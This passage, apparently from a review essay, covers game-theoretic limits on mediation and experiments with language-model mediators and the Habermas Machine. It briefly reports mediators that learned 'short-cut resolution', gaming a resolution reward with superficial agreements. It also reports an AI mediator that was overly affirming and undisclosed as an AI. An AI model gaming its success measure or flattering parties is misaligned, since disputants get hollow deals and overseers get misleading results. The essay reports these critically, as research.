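No procedure can meet all four. Suppose both figures are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. One way to make honesty in each party's interest is to charge the respondent *c* and give the claimant *r*, because then neither party's own report changes the amount they pay or receive. But an outsider would have to supply the difference, *r* − *c*, which averages about 17 per dispute. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure settles only when *r* exceeds *c* by at least 25, which happens in 28 percent of disputes, although a deal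 would benefit both sides in 50 percent. Even a more skillful mediator could not avoid some impasses while still getting honest answers.

### Why a mediator might blur what it has heard

Within these limits a mediator can still help, sometimes by being deliberately vague. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) study one party who knows the facts and another who must act on them. For example, a policyholder knows the size of a loss, which could be anything from 0 to 12,000. The insurer wants to pay exactly the loss, and the policyholder wants 3,000 more.

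If the policyholder simply tells the insurer whether the loss is small or large, the message is worthless. Small claims would bring small payments, so people with small losses would exaggerate until the insurer stopped listening. A mediator can do better with this rule:

- If the policyholder reports a loss below 2,000, recommend 3,000.
- If the policyholder reports a larger loss, recommend 7,000 nine times in ten, and 3,000 otherwise.

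The rule works because it occasionally gives a low recommendation for a large loss. Losses that lead to a recommendation of 3,000 average 3,000, so the insurer is willing to follow it. A policyholder who lost 1,000 and wants 4,000 would rather get 3,000 than gamble on 7,000, so they tell the truth. The rule cuts the insurer's average squared error by a quarter. An arbitrator, whose decisions are binding, could cut it by half without randomness by letting the policyholder choose any payment up to 9,000.

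Whether a mediator is worth having depends on how much the two parties' wishes differ. Goltsman and colleagues show that two rounds of direct talk do as well as the best mediator if the policyholder wants at most 1,500 extra. If the policyholder wants more than 6,000 extra, neither talk nor mediation helps. Between those amounts, a mediator does better than any conversation of fixed length.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, apply a similar idea to disputes in which each side may be strong or weak. The version that Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested has convenient numbers. Two players divide 100 points, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. If they fight, only 70 points are left. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and equals get 35 each. Each player privately tells the mediator whether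 they are strong or weak, and the mediator follows a published rule:

| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 in favor of the strong player five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 half the time, otherwise walks out and they fight |

A strong player who knew that the opponent was weak would reject 50 and fight for 70. But under this rule, a strong player offered 50 faces another strong player with probability 4/7 and a weak one with probability 3/7. Fighting is worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, so accepting is no worse. The threat of walking out deters weak players from claiming to be strong, because one who does may end up fighting a strong player and getting zero points. A weak player averages 43.75 points whether honest or not. If everyone is honest and accepts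 the recommendations, 87.5 percent of disputes end peacefully, compared with 80 percent under the best rule that doesn't blur the reports.

Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator prevents as many fights as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. Their conclusion is more hopeful than Fey and Ramsay's because they model a different kind of secret, in which one side's strength also changes what the other would get from a fight. In a lawsuit, an email that proves the contractor's case is that kind of secret. Fey and Ramsay study secrets like how much the contractor dreads a trial, and a mediator adds nothing in those cases.

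The mediator must also keep reports confidential and walk out when the rule requires it, even if a deal seems within reach. Hörner and colleagues concede that without this commitment, a mediator may do no better than direct talks. Casella and colleagues think professional mediators can keep the commitment because they have long-term reputations to protect. Peacemaking can also have side effects before a dispute begins. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) note that institutions that make war less likely also make starting a dispute less risky, and so may encourage states to arm. Casella and colleagues report that the blurring form of mediation is the exception to this effect in that model.

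### A computer mediator that made people more honest

Casella and colleagues ran the game with 144 participants, most of them students. A computer played the mediator, and its rule stayed on screen throughout. Weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they wrote directly to their opponent. But about the same share of disputes ended peacefully, 55 percent with the computer and 57 percent with direct messages. A second version, with fewer strong players and no blurring, gave a similar result.

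Part of the explanation is that the blurring rule leaves a strong player who is offered 50 exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting, so if the player suspects that anyone else is lying, fighting becomes the better choice. Strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 offers. Many deviations also caused a fight while barely reducing the payoff of the player who deviated.

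With student volunteers as mediators, 50 percent of disputes ended peacefully, slightly fewer than with the computer. The students were untrained, had no reputation to protect and published no rule, so we can't conclude much about professionals from the comparison. But the experiment shows that people may be franker with a confidential program and still fail to agree.

In *Shuttle diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) avoid the limit on efficient deals by dropping the assumption that parties know their own values from the start. In their example, an item is worth between 0 and 100 to the buyer and between 0 and 100 to the seller, and the mediator posts a price of 50. The mediator meets each side privately and helps them rule out the most extreme values first, then less extreme ones. The first to discover their own value decides whether the sale goes ahead. The sale then happens exactly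 when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. No single round of mediation can guarantee this result.

This explains why patient shuttling could be useful, but it is demanding for the parties. If an item is worth 90 to the buyer and 70 to the seller, and the buyer finds out first and buys it at 50, the seller has sold something worth 70 to her before she could discover that. If a mediator controlled what people learned in order to get their agreement, it would be hard to call that agreement informed consent.

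### One language model in thousands of disputes

None of these researchers tested a language model, so applying their results to one is inference. Some of their assumptions seem easier for software to meet. Kydd objects that the mediator in models like these is "really an automaton", since a real mediator who wanted peace would not walk out on parties who could still settle. This objection is much weaker for a computer program, because its owner can publish a rule and put the decision to walk out in ordinary code, leaving the language model to handle the conversation. If the language model decides when to quit, the commitment is weaker, because a party can try to persuade it to stay.

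Reputation could also work better. A system that handles thousands of disputes produces a large enough record for an auditor to check whether it calls too many respondents tough. The owner would have to keep the record and let someone independent examine it, without exposing what people said in confidence. An update to the model could make the old record a poor guide to the new version.

Independent information is harder to supply. A language model may know how courts usually treat unpaid bills, but Fey and Ramsay count only knowledge that the disputants can't get for themselves, and either party can ask a similar model the same question. A database of past settlements might qualify, as might documents, such as bank records, that the model checks for both sides with their consent. Without such a source, the model depends on what the parties tell it, and they have the same reasons to bluff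 as they would with a human mediator.

Software can also have a stake in settlement. If a company charges for each agreement, or trains its model to produce as many as possible, it gives the software the same incentive as the mediator whom Kydd's claimant ignores. A flat fee and training that doesn't reward settlement for its own sake would remove much of that incentive, but disputants would need a way to verify both.

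## How language-model mediators work and how they perform in disputes

Most language-model mediators work in a group chat. Each time a disputant posts a message, the software sends the model the conversation so far and written instructions on how to mediate. The model first decides whether to step in. If it doesn't, the turn passes to the other disputant. Otherwise it drafts a message, the software posts it for both sides to read, and the disputants carry on. This repeats until they agree, someone walks away or they run out of turns.

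Suppose a contractor writes that a client is a cheat, and the client answers that the contractor can't do the job. The mediating model might wait until after the second insult, then ask the client which parts of the work would need fixing before they paid. The timing can matter as much as the wording, because a model that usually steps in right after the contractor's messages will seem to be correcting the contractor, however polite it is.

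This loop is like a joint session without caucuses, since everyone reads everything. It differs from the Habermas Machine, which collects opinions from a group and drafts a statement for its members to endorse.

### A two-model mediator in a refund dispute

Hale and Gratch built their mediator from two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini. After each message in the dispute, GPT-5 mini rates from 1 to 10 how much the parties need a mediator. If the rating is above 7, GPT-5 writes the mediator's message. This saves time because GPT-5 mini is faster and GPT-5 runs only when the mediator needs to send a message. The instructions list five reasons to step in: the argument is getting hostile, the talks are stuck, the parties misunderstand each other, one side is demanding something the other can't give, or someone asks for help.

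In the dispute, a buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. They argue over the refund, their hostile reviews of each other and who should apologize. All 164 human disputants played the seller. Each divided 100 points among the issues and could earn up to $3 on top of a $3.50 fee by getting what they had said they wanted. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, played the buyer and put 57 of its points on the refund.

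Some sellers had the AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The human mediators were novices from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, and the bonus was larger if the deal captured more of the possible joint gains.

Both kinds of mediator could see how the buyer and the seller had divided their points, which a real mediator would have to find out. The experiment therefore tests how well a mediator uses private information, but not the harder job of getting it.

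| Mediator | Disputes | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI group had the fewest impasses, but the differences are not statistically significant (p = .53). Differences at least this large would appear about half the time even if the mediator had no effect. The 7-point gap between the AI mediator and no mediator has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the AI could have prevented many impasses or caused a few. Researchers would need about 390 disputes in each group to reliably detect a drop in the impasse rate from 54 to 44 percent.

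The impasse rates are also unusually high. When people play both sides of the jersey dispute, about one in five negotiations ends in impasse. Hale and Gratch used a model as the buyer partly to create situations that needed a mediator, and it seems to have worked. But a message that persuades a seller arguing with GPT-4o may not help two angry people arguing with each other.

### Calmer sellers and more trades

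The AI mediator did better than the human mediators at calming people down. Hale and Gratch had another model, GPT-4.1, score the emotion in each message. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sellers' negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness) fell from an average of 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly around the human mediators' messages.

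People often calm down after their angriest moments, whether or not a mediator steps in. To check for this, Hale and Gratch ran the small model on disputes that had no mediator and marked where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points, which suggests that the AI's messages had an effect. But the emotion scores are rough. GPT-4.1's scores agreed moderately well with people's for anger (a correlation of 0.58), but hardly agreed for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03).

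The AI also suggested trades far more often, at 38 percent of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7 percent for the human novices. Its suggestions were specific, such as when it offered the parties in one dispute a choice between a full refund, if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the shipping, and a partial refund with both reviews updated. A human mediator in a similar deadlock told the parties that both would have to compromise.

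Hale and Gratch think this makes the AI more like an evaluative mediator than a facilitative one. If so, the technique it uses most has had more mixed results among human mediators than asking the parties for their own solutions.

The extra suggestions may have led to better deals. The AI's advantage over the human novices in joint points grew with the dispute's integrative potential, but this result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). When Hale and Gratch analyzed each side separately, the pattern was significant for the seller's points (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16). This does not show that the AI favored sellers, because the estimated effects were fairly similar and nobody tested the difference between them.

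The comparison also leaves out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI did better than no mediator. An impasse counts as zero points for both sides, so the totals combine how often the parties reached a deal with how good the deals were.

The typical dispute also left little to trade. By the formula given earlier, the integrative potential between this buyer and a seller with average priorities is only about 0.08, compared with 0.28 for the contractor and the client. Any large joint gains had to come from disputes with sellers whose priorities were unusual.

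### Earlier comparisons with people

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with the researchers themselves and six law students on 50 invented disputes, each only four messages long. Evaluators who did not know who had written each message rated the model's messages at least as good as the human ones in 84 percent of cases, and better in 60 percent. They also rated the model's messages well for neutrality, partly because the human writers sometimes said who was at fault. The model's advantage was smaller in choosing the type of intervention, where its choice was rated better in 22 disputes, worse in 19 and equal in 9. None of the writers or evaluators had any experience of mediation, and no disputants responded to the messages.

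*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), by Hale, Kim and colleagues, reports two earlier studies that also used the jersey dispute. In the first, GPT-4 read old transcripts message by message and rated how badly each dispute needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those the parties resolved, so it could detect trouble from the conversation alone. When 106 people compared the model's interventions with those of human novices, 71 preferred the model's and 35 the humans'.

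The second study was live, but only human novices mediated. Afterward, Hale and colleagues removed the mediators' messages from the 98 transcripts and asked GPT-4o where it would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was closer to the model's, 11 percent ended in impasse, compared with 29 percent in the other half. Disputants also rated the process as fairer when the timing was closer.

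Closer agreement on timing between the model and the human mediator went with fewer impasses, but calm disputes could explain this even if the model's judgment isn't good. In a calm dispute, neither has a reason to speak, so their timing matches perfectly, and calm disputes usually settle anyway. A second measure avoids this problem by looking only at disputes where the human spoke and checking whether the model would have given the same reason for speaking. More agreement on reasons also went with fewer impasses, but this is still a correlation because nobody randomly assigned mediators to act like the model.

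### When models play the disputants too

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models as the disputants as well. Each simulated party gets a role, a set of priorities and a fallback if the talks fail. Researchers can then run the same dispute many times with different mediators.

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, used models to find real public disputes on the web, such as a fight over closing a New York hospital, and rewrite them with fictional names. They ran each dispute three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs ended in impasse. This left 40 hard disputes, five in each of eight fields. The mediator sees the background and the conversation but has to infer the parties' priorities from what they say.

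After each run, a model rates the agreement on every topic from 1 to 5. These ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged into a consensus score, *S*. The main measure, consensus gain, compares the final score with and without the mediator:

consensus gain = 100 × (*S* mediated − *S* unmediated) / (1 − *S* unmediated)

Suppose that without a mediator, the contractor and the client reach 2 out of 5 on the payment and 3 out of 5 on the review. On the 0-to-1 scale these are 0.25 and 0.5, so *S* is 0.375. With a mediator they reach 3 and 4, and *S* is 0.625. The consensus gain is 100 × (0.625 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 40. The mediator has closed 40 percent of the remaining distance to full agreement, but the two sides haven't settled either issue.

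Yun and colleagues tested each dispute in 15 conditions. Besides the basic version, they ran versions that varied the parties' bargaining style, temper and cultural background, added a third party, or made the history of the dispute five times longer. With eight mediators, this came to 4,800 runs.

The best mediator, GPT-5.4 mini, had an average gain of 34.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was close behind at 33.0, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, had 15.7. Averaged over all eight mediators, the gain was 41.3 in buyer-seller disputes, 35.6 in healthcare disputes, 19.0 in legal disputes and 16.6 in disputes within organizations. Many earlier tests, including the jersey dispute, use buyer-seller disputes, the easiest of the four kinds.

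In the basic version, the best mediator reached 55.8. (Some of that may be luck, since a dispute that failed three times partly by chance would tend to go better on a later run.) The gains shrank when the parties became more difficult:

- When the parties competed hard, the gain fell by between 19 and 64 points, depending on the mediator. The largest drop was for Qwen3-235B, which had done best in the basic version.
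- When both parties were hot-tempered, every mediator did worse. When both were calm, several did about as well as in the basic version.
- Cultural background had the smallest effect, but the gain tended to decline as the parties' profiles moved further from American norms, which is a kind of bias. The profiles were short descriptions of Korean, Chinese and American values, and everyone spoke English, so this is a thin test of mediation across cultures.

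The gain also fell by 14 to 67 points when the parties were accommodating, which is surprising because such people should be easy to help. The formula may be part of the reason, since it caps gains at 100 but doesn't limit losses. A mediator who slightly disturbs a nearly settled dispute therefore gets a very low score. For example, if two accommodating parties would reach 0.9 on their own but only 0.8 with a mediator, the gain is −100.

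Intervening more often did not help. The two mediators that intervened most, after nearly a third of the parties' turns, both finished near the bottom, while the four most successful ones intervened after 16 to 23 percent of turns. Early interventions helped most when the parties were competitive or hot-tempered, and later ones helped most when there was a third party or a long history, perhaps because there was more to summarize.

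### When no mediator does just as well

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School to compare two mediators based on GPT-4.1, one with simple instructions and one more elaborate. The elaborate mediator checks the conversation for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. If the problems seem urgent enough, it drafts three possible responses and picks the one it rates highest.

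The table shows how much the parties' agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations.

| How the parties behave | No mediator | Simple mediator | Elaborate mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

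In every row, the simple mediator was at best slightly better than no mediator. The elaborate one helped most, in relative terms, when the parties competed. When the parties avoided conflict, both mediators made things worse. Parties who avoid conflict start with the easy topics and leave the contentious ones for later, and a mediator that interrupts may disrupt that order.

Liu and colleagues also asked a model to grade how intelligent each intervention was. The grades had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then rose. They point out that a good mediator may need to bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers agreement at first. That could be right, but a high grade from a model is still weak evidence that an intervention worked.

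*From Moderation to Mediation* tested 12 models as mediators in hostile Reddit arguments, using 737 posts. A model acting as judge gave each of them an average score between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10. When another model simulated how the users would reply, the amount of toxic language varied by mediator, but the replies were about equally argumentative whichever model had stepped in. The models' messages were also longer and harder to read than those of human mediators, who asked more questions.

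### Why reported success ranges from 11 to 99 percent

Success rates have been much higher in other simulations. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AgentMediation, which was run on 330 real Chinese civil disputes. The mediator receives the established facts, proposes a solution and discusses it with the parties for up to five rounds. In 82 percent of cases, every simulated party accepted the final proposal, which was the study's criterion for success.

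That figure depends heavily on how the researchers tell the parties to behave. With the same mediator, 99 percent of cases succeeded when every party was told to compromise or collaborate, 29 percent when one party was told to compete, and 11 percent when all of them were told to compete.

Parties can also accept an outcome they are unhappy with. When all the parties were accommodating, 97 percent of cases succeeded, but their satisfaction averaged only 53 out of 100, slightly lower than in the standard version, where fewer cases succeeded. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus.

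*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in simulations based on 972 Chinese cases from published casebooks. A model decided whether each dispute was resolved, and success rates ranged from 54 to 91 percent. Some mediators learned to get disputes marked as resolved by ending the conversation with a superficial agreement that left some of the parties' claims unanswered, which the researchers call "short-cut resolution".

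Wei and colleagues' best mediator resolved 77 percent of disputes after learning from the casebook dialogues. They then trained it further with rewards for resolving disputes, and the rate rose to 91 percent. But their measure of how far the parties moved toward a cooperative attitude barely rose, from 0.97 to 0.99 steps on a four-step scale.

| Test | What counts as success | Result | Comparison |
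|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Every party accepts the final proposal | 82% in the standard version | None for the headline figure |
| Wei and colleagues | A model judges the dispute resolved within 20 turns | 54–91% | 68% when the mediator picks its strategies at random |
| Liu and colleagues | Rise in agreement during the talks | 10.7 points with competing parties | 6.8 points with no mediator |
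| Yun and colleagues | Share of the remaining disagreement closed | 34.4 for the best mediator | Built into the formula |

These results conflict less than they seem to. If 75 percent of the parties in AgentMediation would have reached agreement on their own, a mediator that raises the rate to 82 percent has closed 28 percent of the gap to full agreement (7 of 25 points), slightly worse than the best mediator in SoCRATES. If only 40 percent would have agreed, the mediator has closed 70 percent of the gap, which is excellent. Without an agreement rate for unmediated disputes, we can't tell which case is true.

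The disputes differ too. Yun and colleagues excluded every dispute that settled on its own, while casebooks probably overrepresent cases that a mediator resolved. Simulated parties also agree easily unless told not to. Real people's acceptance rate is somewhere between the 99 percent and 11 percent found in simulated parties, but the simulations can't show where.

### Who gives way, and whether the deal lasts

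Most of these measures ignore which side made the concessions. If the client pays the contractor in full and also takes down the review, they agree on everything and the consensus gain is 100, even though the client got nothing. The trade that gives each side 70 points has the same gain. Hale and Gratch's joint points differ for these two deals (100 and 140), but a joint total can't show whether the same side keeps getting the smaller share. A mediator could do well on every test so far while consistently favoring whoever is more stubborn.

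Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to compare simulated mediations of 20 disputes with versions that other legal experts had written. They preferred the human-written mediator's awareness of fairness in five disputes and the simulated mediator's in two, and saw no difference in the other 13. That is reassuring, but the experts judged the mediator's behavior in a transcript, not whether it would have treated the parties the same way if they had swapped places.

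The mediators' legal knowledge was a more obvious weakness. The main model in AgentMediation cited only 30 percent of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for a case without a search tool, and 36 percent with one. A facilitative mediator can manage without this knowledge, but a party who relies on a model's prediction of how a court would rule could accept much less than they are owed.

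The stakes were also tiny. Sellers in the jersey dispute could lose a $3 bonus, while a parent in a custody case could lose time with a child. The refund was fictional, so nobody could check later whether the seller had sent it. Such checks matter because reaching an agreement made no measurable difference in the long run in the Maryland studies. A trial like Emery's, with real families and a long follow-up, would be far more informative than another simulation. Even a few months of follow-up on small claims over real money would be a good start.

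Stronger models may well do better than these results suggest. Yun and colleagues tested small versions of the commercial models, and in September 2026 Wei and colleagues reported results from GPT-3.5 and other models that were already old. Hale and Gratch used GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. But a more capable model isn't necessarily a better mediator. In SoCRATES, the larger Qwen model had nearly twice the gain of the smaller one, but Nemotron 3, with 120 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), did slightly worse than Gemma 4, with 26 billion. A more capable model might also be better at talking people into bad deals, which would raise its score on most of these tests.

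### Do people trust an AI mediator?

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared an AI with professional mediators only at preparing one person for a negotiation. They asked 38 students to imagine a quarrel with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student talked privately for eight to ten minutes, 20 with the AI and 18 with a professional. The AI used separate GPT-4o modules to estimate the student's priorities, hold the conversation, check each message before it went out, and write a summary for a human mediator to use later.

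Students rated their trust in the mediator from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. Trust rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. These gains are almost the same, but the groups are too small to rule out a real difference. The AI was also instructed not to mention that it was an AI unless the student asked, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people feel about a mediator they know is a machine. The jersey experiment has a similar limitation, because sellers did not learn which of the others were AI until the debriefing.

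The AI was better than the professionals at estimating what the students cared about, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. This is encouraging because Hale and Gratch did not test this skill, having given their mediators both sides' priorities. But the students had no reason to bluff. A contractor who suspects that the mediator will use the truth to push for a lower payment would be harder to read.

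The AI was also too agreeable. About 37 percent of its messages included affirmation, compared with 19 percent of the professionals' messages, and students complained that it was too positive. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important (by 0.36). The lower ratings were probably the better outcome, since a person about to negotiate with two roommates needs to become more flexible.

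Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 17 percent. Trust still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but this time the increase was not statistically significant (p = .21). Perhaps people had trusted the first version partly because it kept agreeing with them, though the samples are too small to be sure. The roommates were fictional, so Bergen and Kraus could not test whether the mediator would have been just as agreeable to them.

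## Drafting statements of common ground for divided groups

A language model can also mediate without joining a conversation, by drafting a statement for a group to endorse. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free and equal citizens can reason together about political decisions.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

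Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure for groups of about five people. One question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts many candidate statements, for example 32.
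3. A second model, called a personalized reward model, reads each member's paragraph and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The software runs an election using the predicted rankings and shows the members statements that did well.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and a real election picks the winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The software drafts revised statements, using the critiques as well as the original opinions, and the members vote again.

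At the end, the members say whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one. They communicate only through the software, never directly, like parties whose mediator shuttles between two rooms.

### An election that nobody's favorite has to win

Suppose five people are considering three statements about the voting age. Statement A supports lowering it to 16, B supports keeping it at 18, and C supports trying 16 in local elections first.

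| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | A | C | B |
| Two people | B | C | A |
| One person | C | A | B |

If the software counted only first choices, C would come last. An instant runoff eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, so it would drop C first, and A would then beat B by 3 to 2.

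The Habermas Machine compares the statements in pairs instead. C beats both A and B by 3 to 2, because B's two supporters prefer C to A and A's two supporters prefer C to B. C therefore wins, although only one person ranks it first.

The counting rule, the Schulze method, always picks a statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. Sometimes there is none, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the method then effectively ignores the narrowest of those victories. It also works well when some statements are near-copies. A language model may well draft ten versions of much the same statement, and these would split their supporters' votes if only first choices were counted.

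### The 2024 experiments

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, they recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were trained to write a good group statement but were not professionals, and they earned a bonus each time the group preferred theirs. The groups chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 percent of the time.

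The machine had a modest advantage over amateur mediators, and only in writing a first draft, since the comparison with human mediators had no critique stage. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

The evidence on perceived impartiality is mixed. When 155 people outside the groups rated the statements, they found the machine's clearer, more informative and less likely to be the writer's own opinion. But their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues list "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages in the article's opening summary, but these ratings don't support that claim.

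The critiques helped. Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so the researchers gave 245 new participants a choice between revised statements that a machine generated using their critiques and statements generated without them. The participants still favored the statements that used their critiques.

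Members also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of the group on one side of a question and the share on the other. A three-to-two split scores 20 points, and a four-to-one split scores 60. Average agreement rose by about eight points. Since one person changing sides moves a group of five by 40 points, the rise equals roughly one net switch in every five discussions. A comparison group of 372 people, who read and rated one another's opinions without any drafted statement, showed no change.

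Opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than whether a person or a machine writes the statement.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions in 2023. They endorsed the statements and converged about as much as the earlier volunteers had. On five of the questions, separate groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change.

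A bias in the model could produce the same pattern. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further toward a position when their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link (p = .15). This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small effect.

### How much influence the minority had

To measure each side's influence, the researchers used software that converts a text into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they used these numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated which weighted average of the majority and minority opinions would match the statement's position. If the majority's opinions averaged 1 on this line and the minority's averaged 0, a statement at 0.71 would give the minority a weight of 0.29.

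On average, 29 percent of a group was in the minority, and the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, so the revised statements over-weighted the minority relative to its size. This is probably because the first statement appeals mostly to the majority, which leaves the minority with more to criticize. The margin of error on the 0.36 is about 0.06, so the true excess could be very small.

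The measure is also rough. An opinion's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with its writer's stated level of agreement, and a statement's tone can move toward the minority while its position stays the same. Members still drifted toward the majority despite the extra weight. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

### Drafts, predictions and counting rules

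In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (January 2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues identify where such a system can become unfair, including in the list of candidate drafts. If none of the drafts expresses a minority's view, no voting method can select one that does. The 2024 system removed exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure variety. Tessler and colleagues recommend that the drafts reflect the range of opinions in the group.

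Errors in the predicted rankings can also be unfair, because a wrong prediction acts like a miscounted vote. In the voting-age example, suppose the software wrongly predicts that the fifth member prefers A to C. A then beats C by 3 to 2 and wins the simulated election, and if the members see only the winner, they never get to consider C. Their later vote can correct mistakes only among the statements they are shown. If the predictions are wrong more often for some kinds of people, such as those who write in a dialect, those people will keep losing influence. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the predictions so that they can correct them, and asking a follow-up question when a prediction is uncertain.

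A bigger model doesn't necessarily solve this. The reward model in the 2024 system was built on Chinchilla, a fairly small and already dated language model, but it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model. Tessler and colleagues attribute this to its training on real participants' rankings. Today's general models are far stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro and might do better, but anyone who wants to use one should first test it on people's actual rankings.

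The counting rule matters too, even if every prediction is right. Suppose five people rate two statements from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Ratings | Head-to-head votes | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9, 9, 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| E | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 2 | 28 | 5 |

The Schulze method picks D, although two people reject it completely. A rule that maximizes total satisfaction picks E, as does one that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied member. DeepMind tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. But they depend on one person's 9 meaning the same as another's, and they reward people who exaggerate. Giving every vote equal weight is only one version of fairness, and it offers little protection to a permanent minority.

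### AI facilitators in live discussions

In other experiments, group members talk to one another and the model joins in. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of three to divide a budget among three charities after a five-minute text chat. The groups' decisions helped determine how the researchers split $7,200 of real donations. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a model that summarized, and one with a model that asked questions when the discussion seemed to be going wrong.

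Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because most groups agreed almost completely by the end of the chat anyway. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. However, turn-taking was no more equal with one, and participants wrote about 14 messages per round instead of 15.

The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less when the questioning model was present, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because a member's unusual proposal began to look like a serious option when a model repeated it in a summary. They had not planned this analysis, so other teams should try to replicate the result. If it holds up, a mediator with no stake in the outcome can still influence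 it by choosing which proposals to repeat.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reviews recent work on live facilitators and describes a similar gap between what people like and what changes. But facilitators may have benefits other than agreement. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to make a decision when each member knew different facts, and found that a GPT-4o facilitator led them to share more information. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested, in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, a bot that raises arguments nobody has mentioned. The bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI.

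A model can also help before the discussion starts. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they believed, which parts they knew and which they assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed a policy in groups of three people who had done the same task.

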